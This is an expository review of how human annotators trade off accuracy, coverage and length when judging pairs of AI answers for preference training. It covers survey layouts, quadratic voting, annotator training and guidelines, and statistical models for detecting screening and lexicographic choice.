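The heart study showed its options in a table with a row for each measure and a column for each option. A third column gave the difference. In one pair, option B raised one-year survival on the waiting list from 53.5% to 67.4%, shown in the table as 692 fewer deaths a year. Option B also lowered the share of patients who received a heart within a year from 77.1% to 75.2%, or 95 fewer transplants. The third column saves respondents from doing subtraction, one of the small mental operations that make weighing options take more effort.

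A table arranged by attribute also makes it easy to stop after comparing one row. In the 1970s the consumer researchers James Bettman and Pradeep Kakkar gave shoppers the same product information organised either by brand or by attribute, and people mostly looked it up in whichever order the display made convenient. A pair of AI answers is organised by option, because each answer is a separate block of text. This encourages annotators to judge each answer as a whole, and makes differences hard to find unless they are as obvious as length. Both layouts affect how people compare options, so a developer could show half the annotators a table of differences and the other half only the answers, to see how much their choices depend on the layout.

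Row position also seems to matter, since the first and last attributes received extra attention in the Dutch survey. Varying the order between annotators prevents this bias from building up on one attribute. Keeping the order fixed for each annotator means they don't have to search for the same row every time.

Colours and highlighting can also change people's answers. In the Dutch survey, purple shading increased the gap that people put between "slight" and "moderate" problems. Jonker and colleagues see this as a welcome correction, because the two levels are hard to tell apart in Dutch. Highlighting the rows that differed made people give less weight to moderate problems and more to severe ones, but the researchers could not identify an earlier distortion that this corrected. If a developer highlighted every factual error in red, annotators would notice more of the errors, but they might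 also treat each as more serious than they would on reflection.

### Sorting first, voting second

Another way to encourage trade-offs is to give people a limited budget. In a quadratic survey, respondents spend credits on votes for or against each item. Casting k votes on an item costs k² credits, so one vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4, and each additional vote costs more than the last. If each vote on an item is worth a fixed amount to the respondent, they do best by casting votes in proportion to those amounts.

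Suppose an annotator has 100 credits to divide between accuracy, coverage and brevity, and n votes for an option use n² credits. Putting all 100 credits on accuracy gives it ten votes. Dropping to nine votes frees 19 credits, enough for four votes on coverage. Annotators can still put everything on their top priority, but they can see what they give up by doing so.

The Crowd Dynamics Lab (2022), a research group that studies these surveys, found that the limited budget and the rising cost of votes were both necessary. When it removed the budget but kept the rising cost, people's answers were no different from ordinary ratings. The lab's *Identifying Preferences Is Harder Than You Think* also reports that quadratic votes on social causes matched people's actual donations more closely than ratings did. For AI training, the items would need to specify how many errors and how many covered parts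 they refer to. Otherwise, eight votes for accuracy and four for coverage don't give an exchange rate between the two.

In *Organize, Then Vote*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to make it easier to divide a budget between many items by splitting the task in two. Respondents first saw one cause at a time and sorted it under "lean positive", "lean neutral" or "lean negative", or skipped it. They then voted on a list arranged in those groups, and could still move causes around. The researchers compared this with an ordinary one-page survey, using lists of six or 24 causes. They analysed data from 40 people, ten for each combination of survey format and list length.

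With the two-stage version, people spent six or seven seconds longer on each cause. On the long list they took 12 minutes instead of 7.5. They changed their votes just as often, about 39 times each, but jumped around the list much less, partly because sorting had already put similar causes next to each other. Median reported workload, on a 100-point scale, fell from 39 to 30 for the short list and rose from 34 to 43 for the long one, but with so few people both differences could be chance.

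Interviews gave some evidence that people thought better when they sorted first. On the long list, nine of the ten people who sorted first talked about wider effects on society or compared many causes at once, compared with three of the ten who didn't. Eleven of the 20 people with the one-page version described settling for a good-enough answer, compared with three of the 20 who sorted first. The drop was larger for the short list, from six to none, although the Crowd Dynamics Lab summary stresses the long one. One researcher did the initial coding of the interviews, and people who spend longer on a task may simply have more to say about it. None of these measures shows whether the votes changed or came closer to what people wanted on reflection.

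A comparable task for AI answers would list the differences between two answers and ask the annotator to mark each difference as favouring A, favouring B or not mattering before choosing an answer. The annotator could still decide on errors alone, but would first have to acknowledge that B covers four more parts.

### When neither answer is better

In 2018 Edmond Awad, Iyad Rahwan and colleagues published the results of the Moral Machine, an online game about self-driving cars that had collected almost 40 million decisions from people around the world. Players saw a car with failed brakes and had to choose whether it stayed on course and killed one group or swerved and killed another. The groups differed in size and in their members' age, sex, fitness and social status, among other things. Players tended to spare humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the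 old.

Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray replied in 2020 that the format had hidden a common view, that the car should treat the two groups equally. When they offered this as a third answer, most people chose it for features such as age, sex and status. They argued that the original game had recorded whom players would save if they had to discriminate, not whether players wanted cars to discriminate at all.

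An invented example shows how both results can be correct. Suppose 90% of people think a car should ignore age, but pick the younger person 60% of the time when forced to choose. The other 10% firmly prefer to save the young. In a forced choice, the younger person is picked 0.9 × 60% + 10% = 64% of the time, which looks like a moderate preference held by most people. If people can also answer "equal", 90% do. A developer who trained a car on the forced choices would build in a preference that 90% of people reject. Forced choices between women and men had the same effect in the matching studies.

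An "equal" button has faults too. Some people may press it to look fair, because equality is a respectable answer, especially when a question names one feature such as age. Others may press it to avoid a hard decision. The survey plan for bowel disease doesn't let people decline a question, because researchers would learn nothing from a declined question about how people trade one attribute for another.

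But people decline to choose for different reasons, and separate buttons can record them. Shi describes a 2017 interface for training simulated robots in which people pressed one key for a tie and another for "can't tell". The developers counted a tie as half a pick for each side and left the "can't tell" answers out of training. In the heart study, people called only 12 of the 260 randomly chosen test pairs too close to call, so a study can offer that option without losing much information.

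A third reason for declining is that both options are unacceptable, and this reason matters most for screening. An annotator who rejects every answer with an error will still pick one if the task requires a choice, and that choice will look like an ordinary preference in the data. *Public preferences for policies promoting a healthy diet* avoids this with two questions. Respondents first chose between two packages of policies, then said whether they preferred the chosen package to no policy at all. An AI developer could likewise ask annotators whether the better answer is good enough to send to a user. An annotator who often says no when both answers contain an error, and yes when one doesn't, is probably applying a cut-off.

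### Answers that are not tables

Changing one quality of a written AI answer also changes others, although everything so far assumes that a developer can set the number of errors, the coverage and the reading time separately. For example, pairs 5 to 9 keep the reading time at three minutes while coverage rises from three parts to twelve. A writer could do that only by treating each part more briefly, so an annotator who rejects the twelve-part answer may be objecting to its density rather than its error.

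One remedy is a controlled rewrite, in which the developer starts with a real answer and changes one quality at a time, for example by replacing a correct date with a wrong one or deleting the paragraph on one part of the question. Chen and colleagues used such edits to test AI judges. Accuracy is the easiest quality to change on its own, since swapping one fact for another barely affects length or style. When changing coverage, the developer could let length change too and use pairs like 1 to 4 to estimate how much annotators mind the extra reading.

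Language models can produce such rewrites cheaply, but they tend to change more than they should. For example, a model that adds a missing part may also tidy up the rest of the answer. To catch this, people who take no part in the main task could list every difference they see between the original and the rewrite. To measure the effect of rewriting itself, annotators could also compare some answers with paraphrases that have the same errors, coverage and length. If they consistently prefer the paraphrases, the developer can subtract that effect from the other results.

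A second remedy keeps the answers the same but changes how they are displayed. Shi describes DxHF, an interface in which a language model breaks two answers into lists of factual claims. It links claims on the same subject, labels each link with a keyword and fades claims that have little to do with the question. Annotators can switch back to the full text before they choose. The result is close to a table, so annotators can quickly see when one answer covers a subject and the other doesn't. However, the language model now determines which differences are visible. The list doesn't show tone or clarity, and the fading signals to annotators which claims to treat as unimportant.

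Neither remedy ensures that annotators notice an error. An annotator who picks B may be willing to accept its error in return for coverage, or may have missed it. To separate the two, a developer could mark the error for only half the annotators. Choices in the marked half show how people trade a known error against coverage, though they overstate people's aversion to errors if marking makes errors seem worse. The difference between the halves shows how much of the apparent tolerance for errors comes from not seeing them.

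## Can wording, instructions or training change how annotators weigh?

In experiments with a driving game, a short lesson changed how people chose, while rewording the question had smaller and less predictable effects. Written guidelines for AI annotators often rank the criteria. A ranking can make the data follow a lexicographic rule even when every annotator would otherwise have weighed the trade-offs.

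### A game with known rewards

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, changed people's choices to fit a statistical model, whereas researchers usually look for a model that fits the choices.

The researchers used a game in which a van crosses a grid. Reaching the destination earns 50 points and hitting a sheep loses 50, and either ends the game. Any other move loses 1 point on ordinary road or 2 on brick. Coins add 1 point and roadblocks subtract 1. Players learned these rewards by driving the van, then compared pairs of short paths, usually of three moves each. The learning algorithm received only the players' choices, so the researchers could check whether it recovered the rewards they had taught.

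In the most common model, people compare partial return, the sum of the rewards along each path. In another, they compare regret, which is how far each path falls short of the best possible decisions. Suppose the van starts five moves from the destination on ordinary road. On one path it drives three moves towards the destination, for −3 points. On the other it drives three moves away and picks up a coin on the last one, for −2. The detour's partial return is one point higher, so under the first model people would favour the detour. But after the direct path the van can still earn 49 points, for a final score of 46, the best available from the start. After the detour it can earn only 43 more, for a final score of 41. The detour has a regret of 5 and the direct path a regret of 0, so under the regret model people would favour the direct path.

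The researchers also considered the change in expected return, meaning how much a path improves or worsens the van's prospects, including points already earned. Without chance events, this measure ranks paths from the same start exactly as regret does. To separate the two measures, the researchers added tunnels that send the van to a random exit. Two vans might both be right to enter a tunnel, but one might come out next to the destination and the other far away. Both have zero regret because both decided well, but the lucky one has a higher change in expected return.

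### Displayed totals, lessons and new questions

In the first experiment, 39 people saw each path's points so far, 43 saw how much each path had given up compared with the best possible score, and 42 saw only the paths. Nobody told the people who saw figures to use them. The experiment was a proof of concept, because calculating the figures requires knowing the rewards, and a developer who already knew what annotators valued wouldn't need to ask them.

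The training experiment had ten people per condition, each judging 50 pairs. Those trained towards partial return practised calculating the score so far, then judged practice pairs and learned whether they had chosen correctly. They also learned what to ignore, such as a van's good position for scoring later. They had to say which path had the highest "score so far", while the control group said which path they preferred, so the results combine the effects of the lesson and the wording.

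Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then gave the same lessons to new groups of ten and tested them on a space game with different rewards. In a further experiment, with nine people per condition, they changed only the question. They used "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage partial return and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage regret. They repeated the wording test in the game with tunnels, with ten people per condition.

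| What changed | Target model | Choices that fit it, control | Choices that fit it, after the change | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Totals displayed | Partial return | 49% | 75% | Better |
| Totals displayed | Regret | 56% | 76% | Better |
| Training | Partial return | 54% | 76% | Worse |
| Training | Regret | 69% | 75% | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 60% | 86% | Better |
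| Training, then a new game | Regret | 73% | 73% | Better |
| Question | Partial return | 55% | 65% | Better |
| Question | Regret | 70% | 69% | Better |
| Question, with tunnels | Change in expected return | 68% | 69% | Better |
| Question, with tunnels | Regret | 66% | 61% | Mixed |

Showing people totals and training them in the same game both had clear effects, but training towards regret did not carry over to the new game. The researchers suspect fatigue, because people who had learned to calculate regret found it harder to stay focused than those who had learned partial return, and rated themselves worse at the calculation. There was also less room for improvement, because 73% of the control group's choices already fitted the regret model.

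In the game without tunnels, rewording the question had a significant effect only for partial return. In the game with tunnels, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage people to consider the change in expected return, but the question shifted choices significantly towards the regret model instead.

These experiments had only ten people per condition, so one unusual person could supply a tenth of a condition's data, and the statistical tests treat that person's 50 choices as separate observations. The researchers also replaced many participants who misunderstood the game or failed an attention check. They removed 52 of 109 people in the original training and wording experiments, so the results describe those who understood the task.

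### When people follow the model and the reward gets worse

A reward counted as good if a van that followed it got at least 90% of the way from random driving to the best possible performance. The researchers compared how often rewards met this standard across datasets of different sizes, but did not run a formal statistical test.

Training people towards partial return made them follow that model much more closely, but the learned reward got worse. (The paper's conclusion says that all the training improved the learned reward, but its summary of results lists this case as an exception.) The reward probably got worse because the pairs didn't contain enough information. If both paths have three moves, adding 2 points to the reward for every move adds 6 to both totals and leaves every choice unchanged. But an ordinary move would then gain a point instead of losing one, and the best plan would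 be to keep driving forever. Only pairs in which one path ends early can rule this out. When the researchers added 50 artificial pairs in which one path reached the destination early, the learned reward improved.

In the space game, by contrast, people trained towards regret followed that model no more closely than the control group, but their choices produced a better reward. A developer therefore can't judge training by how well annotators' choices fit the model afterwards. The pairs must also contain the trade-off, which pairs with equal numbers of errors don't.

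### Did the players weigh?

Partial return sums several kinds of reward, so annotators who follow it let a gain of one kind make up for a loss of another. In the delivery game, for example, a coin makes up for a roadblock. The training results suggest that people can learn to do this quickly when someone gives them the exchange rates and the arithmetic is easy.

No experiment tested whether the players were screening, and the rewards make it hard to tell. Roads, coins and roadblocks can shift the score by at most 9 points in three moves, so avoiding a sheep always outweighs them. Someone who refused to hit a sheep under any circumstances would choose the same paths as someone who counted it as a loss of 50 points. The attention check also removed anyone who chose a path that hit a sheep when the other path didn't. The smaller rewards are worth one point each, so players could find the better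 path by counting good and bad things, without deciding how much each mattered.

The space game has more varied rewards. An asteroid field takes away 10 more points than ordinary space, a gold nugget adds 3 and a piece of junk takes away 1. But in three-move paths, a person who compared asteroids first, then nuggets, then junk would almost always pick the path with the higher total. Exceptions occur only when one path has a nugget on every move and the other has at least two pieces of junk. A lexicographic rule like this could have produced the 86% in the table, the highest figure in any of the experiments.

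Annotators of AI answers also have a harder job than the players, because nobody gives them the points and they have to decide themselves how many covered parts make up for an error. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add that the differences between their models largely disappear when people judge a single answer, and expect their methods to be most useful for training AI systems on longer sequences of decisions.

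### Guidelines that rank the criteria

AI developers seldom teach annotators a formula, but many of their written guidelines say which criterion comes first. OpenAI changed the order partway through its work on InstructGPT, which it released in 2022. While collecting training data, it told annotators to put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, it told them that truthfulness and harmlessness usually mattered more. The evaluation instructions made an exception if one answer was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task didn't involve a high-stakes subject such as medicine or law. The exception describes a trade-off, but annotators had to decide what "much" and "slightly" meant.

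Recent guidelines still rank criteria. In *PLLuM* (2025), a paper on a family of Polish language models, annotators ranked answers first by correctness and helpfulness. They used fluency, safety, fairness, coherence and length only when those two left the order unclear.

In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 16 experts compare long research reports written by AI systems. The guidelines called for an overall judgement and set no fixed weights, because the researchers wanted to capture how people trade criteria off. But when criteria favoured different reports, annotators were to use a priority order as a tie-breaker: whether the report answered the question, then usefulness, completeness and coherence.

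Every trade-off involves criteria that disagree, so an annotator who applied the guidelines' priority order to every disagreement would never weigh a trade-off. Another annotator who used the order only to break ties between reports that seemed equally good overall would weigh nearly every trade-off. Both could claim to be following the guidelines, but their choices would mean different things.

Some guidelines have annotators judge only one criterion. Annotators for *PADMÉ* (2026), which tests AI judges of conversations with AI agents, had to "judge one criterion, and nothing else", even if the conversation that did better on it failed the task. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) had people rate helpfulness without considering safety. This instructed form of attribute non-attendance does little harm if the developer records which criterion applied and collects separate judgements on the others.

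The guidelines lead to different choices between answer A, which has no errors but covers only two of six parts, and answer B, which is longer and covers all six parts but has one error.

| Guideline | What comes first | Likely choice |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, training | Helpfulness | B |
| InstructGPT, evaluation | Truthfulness and harmlessness, with exceptions | A, unless the error is slight and the stakes are low |
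| *PLLuM* | Correctness and helpfulness | Unclear, because "correctness" covers both errors and serious omissions |
| Lv and colleagues | Answering the question asked | B |
| *PADMÉ* | Whichever criterion the developer names | A for accuracy, B for coverage |

Suppose all the annotators weigh the answers with the coefficients from the earlier example, so that each picks B 69% of the time and any two agree 57% of the time. If the developer then tells them to put accuracy first and use coverage only to break ties, and they comply, they will all pick A every time. Agreement rises to 100%, which looks like an improvement in quality, but the choices no longer contain information about how much coverage would make up for an error. An analyst who didn't know about the instruction would conclude that everyone screens on errors. If the instruction had put coverage first, the same people would all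 have picked B.

A rule that lets length count only as a tie-breaker can make annotators choose answers they would otherwise reject. An annotator who thinks covering one more part of the question is worth two extra minutes of reading would normally reject an answer that takes four extra minutes to do so. Under the rule, the annotator has to choose it. A developer might add such a rule to stop annotators from favouring answers just because they are long, but a reward model trained on these choices would learn that any gain in coverage justifies any amount of reading.

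The same rankings can also be given to AI judges. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gave its AI judges nearly the same guidelines as its human annotators, so a ranking written for a small group of people could affect a much larger number of AI labels.

Other instructions discourage shortcuts. *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (2026), a study of creative ideas for images, gave annotators a checklist for each quality but forbade them to choose an answer by counting the items it satisfied, a form of tallying. In *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025), crowd workers paid one cent per comparison had to balance helpfulness and verbosity with weights of 0.7071 each. Because neither quality had units, the weights didn't specify how much of one was worth a given amount of the other. These papers describe data collection rather than experiments on guidelines,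 so they don't show how closely annotators followed the instructions.

### Does training create the preference it measures?

If a developer teaches annotators to weigh trade-offs and then finds trade-offs in their choices, the lesson may have caused them. Preferences that people form on the spot are especially susceptible to this, and Ghafouri and colleagues warn that developers then mistake the effects of the task for human values. People also respond differently to the same treatment when it is described as having a 10% mortality rate instead of a 90% survival rate. A lesson full of examples about coverage could similarly make coverage seem more important.

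Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that their methods change only how people turn their underlying rewards into choices, not the rewards themselves. They considered whether the lessons had simply taught people the game's rewards better. If so, one group's choices should have fitted every model best, but each group's choices fitted the model it had been steered towards. Because the true rewards were known, the researchers could also show that influencing people often made those rewards easier to recover.

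This is good evidence that influence can improve measurement, but the main objection hardly applies in this setting. The players had no prior views about what a coin was worth to a van. The researchers told them the rewards, tested whether they remembered them and excluded many who didn't, so the experiments couldn't show whether the lessons would change people's existing values. With AI answers, nobody has a list of an annotator's true exchange rates to compare the results with.

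The players also didn't fully accept what they were taught. When asked how often they agreed that the path with the higher score so far was better, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), people trained towards partial return averaged 4.2. Those trained towards regret gave 6.3. Yet both groups followed their rule in about 75% of choices, so someone who saw only the choices couldn't tell that one group had doubts.

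Not trying to influence annotators wouldn't give a neutral measurement either. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which people changed their answers when they believed they were training an AI system, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm. Layout and vague questions also influence answers. "Which answer is better?", for example, leaves each annotator to decide what "better" means. A more specific question gives the developer a clearer answer, but it may change the choice simply because it asks about something else.

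How much this matters depends on whose preferences the labels should express. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes an "extension" model, in which annotators apply the designers' judgement to more cases than the designers could label themselves. InstructGPT's creators were open about doing this, writing that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They were also less likely to keep annotators who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. If a company has decided that accuracy comes first, telling annotators to apply that rule isn't a measurement error unless the company then presents the result as what people want.

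Annotator tests can blur the distinction between misunderstanding the criteria and weighing them differently. Lv and colleagues had every expert judge 20 practice pairs and required at least 80% agreement with labels the researchers had agreed on. They say they wanted a shared understanding of the criteria, not a single taste. But an expert who understood every criterion and made a different trade-off in five of the 20 pairs would score 75% and fail. The short reasons annotators wrote for each choice might show whether someone had misread a criterion or weighted it differently.

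Teaching people to look at every difference before choosing is easier to defend than teaching them what each difference is worth. A developer could check whether a lesson taught only the habit of looking by randomly assigning annotators to one of two versions. The practice examples would treat an error as equal to two missing parts of an answer in one version and four in the other. If the two groups later accepted errors at different rates, the examples had taught them how much weight to give an error. The developer could also include people who had already said, after seeing what their rule implied, that no amount of coverage excuses a wrong drug dose. A lesson that only helped people express their views should not change their minds about this.

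## Can the trade-offs be recovered in the analysis afterwards?

Developers have often collected their comparisons already, so they can't change the lesson or the layout, but they can replace the standard choice model with one that allows for annotators' shortcuts. If each annotator answered several questions, developers can often use such a model to identify who weighed and who screened, and to recover the exchange rates of those who weighed. It can't produce an exchange rate for someone who never accepted a trade. Researchers have tested these models on choices about tablets, cameras, fishing trips and kidney patients rather than AI answers.

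### Splitting a mixed population

In the invented population from earlier, 60% of annotators weigh the trade-offs and pick answer B over A 69% of the time, while the other 40% screen on errors and always pick A. B wins 41.4% of the comparisons, the same share as if every annotator picked it 41.4% of the time.

A second question helps. Suppose each annotator judges two pairs like A and B:

| Picks | If everyone is alike | If 60% weigh and 40% screen |
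|---|---|---|
| B twice | 17.1% | 28.6% |
| B once | 48.5% | 25.7% |
| A twice | 34.3% | 45.8% |

B's overall share is the same in both columns, but people in the mixed population repeat their choices more often. If screeners never pick B, dividing 28.6% by 41.4% gives the chance that a weigher picks B, 0.69, and dividing 41.4% by 0.69 gives the weighers' share of the population, 60%. With three pairs per person, the analyst could also estimate how often screeners pick B instead of assuming that they never do.

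Statisticians call this a latent class model, because nobody observes which class a person belongs to. The likelihood of one annotator's answers is the share of weighers times the chance that a weigher would give all those answers, plus the share of screeners times the chance that a screener would. The analyst looks for the shares and weights that make everyone's answers most probable. A common algorithm, expectation-maximisation, starts with a guess at these values and calculates how likely each person is to belong to each class. It then refits each class, counting people's answers in proportion to those probabilities, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

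The same calculation can also be used to classify individual annotators. An annotator who picks A once has a 68% chance of being a screener, and one who picks A four times out of four has a 99% chance. A single pick of B reduces the chance to zero, which is too strict because people sometimes click the wrong button. If the model instead assumes that screeners pick B by mistake 2% of the time, an annotator who picks A seven times and B once has a 98% chance of being a screener.

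If the pairs vary enough, the weighers' answers also give their exchange rate of two parts per error. A single model fitted to the pooled picks put A ahead by about 0.35. In the split model, B is ahead by 0.8 for 60% of the annotators, and the other 40% always want A. This shows the developer the disagreement, but the developer still has to decide what to do about it.

### Weights of zero

Economists usually detect attribute non-attendance with latent class models. In a common version, each class ignores a different set of attributes. The analyst fixes an attribute's weight at zero in the classes that ignore it and keeps it the same in all the others. Three attributes give eight possible classes and six give 64, so analysts often test only a few of the classes.

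People who ignore everything except errors differ from people who follow a lexicographic rule. With the weighers' weight of −1.0 per error, the first group would pick the answer with one fewer error 73% of the time rather than always. They would also choose at random between answers with the same number of errors, whereas someone following a lexicographic rule would compare coverage.

Hindsley, Morgan and Whitehead (2026), in *Non-Attendance to Attribute Non-Attendance in Stated Preference Research*, used only two classes, one that attended to everything and one in which every weight was zero. They reanalysed a survey in which 906 people living around Sarasota Bay, Florida, chose between plans for restoring the bay, each with a one-off tax. About a quarter fell into the zero class. Allowing for them raised the estimated weight on tax by 50% and the weights on the benefits by 20% to 28%. Willingness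 to pay for a benefit is its weight divided by the weight on tax, so it fell. The value of one more ecological park, for example, dropped from $124 to $101.

The correction can also raise an estimate. In a survey of 485 anglers about charter fishing trips, 45% fell into the zero class, and the correction raised the estimated value of a captain with a known reputation from $372 to $513. A developer therefore can't apply a standard discount for inattention. Yet many economists don't check for it. Hindsley and colleagues found 70 suitable articles in six leading journals from 2021 to 2025, and 48 never mentioned the problem.

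However, a small weight can look like zero. Suppose half of a group of annotators lose 0.2 points of value for each extra minute of reading, the other half lose 0.02, and reading times in the task differ by at most four minutes. Even a four-minute difference would raise how often the less sensitive annotators pick the shorter response only from 50% to 52%. An analyst would need roughly 5,000 such comparisons to have a good chance of detecting that shift. An analyst using a model that permits only zero or one other weight would probably conclude that half the annotators ignored reading time. But if the less sensitive annotators value a covered part at 0.5 points, they would give one up to save more than 25 minutes.

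Hess, Stathopoulos and Campbell (2013), in *It's not that I don't care, I just don't care very much*, argue that many published estimates contain this mistake. In three case studies, they estimated both weights instead of fixing one at zero. This model fitted better and suggested that far fewer people had ignored an attribute, or perhaps none. A model that allowed for zeros and also let weights vary continuously between people sharply reduced the estimated number too. Hindsley and colleagues accept that varied tastes can be mistaken for non-attendance, and they recommend this kind of combined model where that is a concern. They add that a model of varied tastes alone doesn't explicitly capture people who ignore an attribute.

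Even when a weight is truly zero, the annotator may have overlooked that B takes longer to read, or may have noticed and not minded. In the first case, the developer might reasonably borrow a weight from more attentive annotators, but in the second, doing so would replace the annotator's real preference with someone else's.

### Cut-offs before weights

Other models let people reject some options and weigh the rest. In Gilbride and Allenby (2004), in *A Choice Model with Conjunctive, Disjunctive, and Compensatory Screening Rules*, an option that fails the screen has no chance of being chosen, and a random utility model covers the others. A logistic version for two answers is

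P(A over B) = s(A)·e^V(A) / [s(A)·e^V(A) + s(B)·e^V(B)]

where V is an answer's value and s is 1 if the answer passes the screen and 0 if it fails. Under a conjunctive rule, an answer must pass every cut-off, while under a disjunctive rule one is enough. Jedidi and Kohli (2005) generalise both, so that an answer might, for instance, have to pass two cut-offs out of three. If both answers fail, the formula divides zero by zero, and the analyst has to add a rule for forced choices.

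The analyst has to infer annotators' cut-offs from the answers they pick. An annotator who deliberately picks an answer with one error can't have a limit of zero errors. The analyst learns less from a rejected answer, because it may have failed the screen or passed and then lost to an answer the annotator preferred for other reasons.

If an annotator in the twelve-pair design accepts one error for three more parts but refuses two errors for ten more, they may have a limit of one error, or they may be weighing errors against parts and counting a second error much more heavily than the first. Only further offers could distinguish the two.

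Gilbride and Allenby estimated from camera choices that 92% of respondents screened on at least one attribute. The reason for screening is harder to establish. *Estimating Heterogeneous EBA and Economic Screening Rule Choice Models* tests a model in which people have an economic reason to screen on some attributes and not others. On data from a commercial survey, this model did better than elimination by aspects but only about as well as a conjunctive rule. It could therefore be hard to tell whether someone screened to save effort or because they had firm requirements.

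### Searching for a person's order

An analyst can also search for the lexicographic rule that best matches someone's choices. This is hard because even 20 features, such as "is an iPad" or "costs at most $299", can be put in about 2.4 quintillion orders. The greedy method that Kohli and Jedidi used for laptops builds an order step by step. It finds an order that matches every choice if one exists, but it can miss the best order when some choices are inconsistent.

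In *Randomized Algorithms for Lexicographic Inference*, Kohli, Boughanmi and Kohli (2019) search random orders of the features instead. They first use the formula for elimination by aspects to find the feature weights that make a person's choices most probable. Their algorithm then draws 1,000 random orders in which features with larger weights tend to come earlier, and keeps the order that predicts the most choices.

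They tested the method on 137 people who were interested in buying a tablet. Each person chose from 15 sets of three tablets, and no tablet in a set was better than another in every respect.

| Model fitted to individuals | Comparisons used for fitting | Comparisons held back |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 84% | 76% |
| Order from the greedy method | 87% | 78% |
| Order from the randomised method | 95% | 82% |

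The randomised method matched every choice for 53 people. It ranked price first for 46% of the sample, brand for 31% and another feature for 23%. A person's ranking predicts what they will do when their top feature is unavailable. For example, 41% of people who looked for an iPad first would turn to another brand if they couldn't get one, most of them to a Galaxy.

The perfect matches are weak evidence of lexicographic choice, since each person supplied only 30 comparisons and so many possible orders could be fitted to them. Weighted sums fitted to each person separately also matched almost every choice, yet predicted only 76% of the comparisons held back. The six-point lead on those comparisons is better evidence, but it doesn't prove that people refused to make trade-offs, because a weighted sum with a separate weight for each feature can reproduce any of these orders. The weighted sum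 in the table probably did worse because its fitting method pulls each person's weights towards the group average, which can make someone with a strict order appear to make trade-offs.

### Editing features, then adding them up

Cousins and colleagues allow for a wider range of habits. In their model, a person first edits each feature, perhaps by ignoring it, applying a threshold or giving less credit for each further increase, and then combines the edited features to make a choice. An annotator might reduce "three errors" to "has errors", for example. The model learns the edits from each person's choices, and one feature can affect how the person edits the others.

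They derive the model from five axioms:

- The order in which the two options appear doesn't affect the choice.
- The chance of picking X over Z follows from the chances of picking X over Y and Y over Z.
- For any option and any chance strictly between 0 and 1, there is another option against which it wins with that chance.
- The effect of changing two features together follows from the effects of changing each one alone.
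- A weaker version of the previous axiom lets chosen features, such as whether a patient has dependents, alter the effects of the others.

Cousins and colleagues prove that under the first three axioms, each option has a score, and the chance of picking one option over another depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding the fourth axiom makes the score a sum of features that people edit separately. Replacing the fourth axiom with the fifth lets the edits depend on context. The Bradley-Terry model with a weighted sum is a special case in which people only multiply each feature by a weight.

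These axioms exclude some of the shortcuts described earlier. Someone who always picks X over Y and Z over Y hasn't shown how they would choose between X and Z, so strict rules break the second axiom. Tallying can also break it by producing cycles. The model can still approximate a strict order with steep scores. Cousins and colleagues say their axioms describe how people would ideally decide, and ask whether an AI system should follow that ideal or people's actual decisions.

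They tested the model on choices that 15 participants in one study and 40 in another made between kidney patients. After they removed repeated questions and sessions with failed attention checks, about 383 answers per person remained in the first study and 330 in the second. They fitted a model to 70% of each person's answers and tested it on the rest, using 20 random splits. They also simulated five decision-makers with known rules, each making 1,000 choices.

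| Model | Study One | Study Two | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited features | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Small neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

The new model was barely more accurate than logistic regression for real people. Its advantage was clearer for the simulated people, except for the one who tallied.

However, the models differed on participant P4. Both showed that dependents and drinking mattered most to P4 and that past crimes hardly mattered. In the new model, having one dependent instead of none also counted for much more than having two instead of one, and years of life gained mattered only if the patient had no dependents. Logistic regression captured neither pattern, but it predicted 76% of P4's choices, compared with 78% for the new model, a gap smaller than the variation between random splits.

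Nobody asked P4 whether this description was right. The researchers knew the thresholds for one simulated decision-maker, and the model recovered them, which shows that the method can work. Cousins and colleagues say user studies still need to check how well people understand and trust the models.

### When equal accuracy hides different rules

Two models can each predict 90% of choices correctly and still disagree about some of them. If they disagree on 6% of pairs and each is right on half of those, their overall accuracy is the same, so comparing only average accuracy won't reveal the disagreement. The pairs on which the models disagree are more informative, and a developer who can still reach the annotators should ask them about more such pairs.

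Differences can also appear outside the range of the original task. Patients in P4's study had at most two dependents. Logistic regression would give a patient with five dependents five times as much credit as a patient with one, whereas a threshold would give both the same credit.

AI training makes such differences important because it pushes systems towards high scores. Suppose an annotator gives an answer 0.5 points for each part and takes away 1.5 points if it contains any errors, however many. If the comparisons all involve answers with zero or one error, a model that takes away 1.5 points per error fits equally well. An answer with six parts and one error scores 1.5 under both rules. An answer with eight parts and four errors scores 2.5 under the annotator's rule but −2 under the model's, so the model ranks the two answers in the wrong order.

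Modeling an annotator's shortcut more faithfully can produce a worse training target. The model that copies the annotator's rule would train a system to treat several errors as no worse than one. The annotator might reject that result on seeing it, if "any errors" was only a convenient way to judge answers that never had more than one.

### What the answers never showed

An annotator who refused every trade on six-part questions may need seven more answered parts to accept an error, or may never accept one. None of these methods can distinguish the two explanations. If the annotator chose consistently, both explanations fit the choices equally well in any model that can represent them.

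Software may still report an exchange rate, particularly if it uses the rest of the group to estimate each person's weights. Suppose an annotator has refused to accept an error in return for up to four more parts, and the analyst assumes that exchange rates across the group follow a bell curve centred on two parts. The average rate among people above four is then 5.1 parts if the curve's standard deviation is two parts, and 6.6 if it is four. This difference comes entirely from the assumed standard deviation, because the annotator's refusals are the same in both cases.

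The choice of questions limits screening models too. According to *Efficient Choice Designs for a Consider-Then-Choose Model*, earlier research on choosing efficient survey questions assumed that people weigh every option. The paper develops a separate method for people who screen first, because questions that measure weights well may reveal little about cut-offs.

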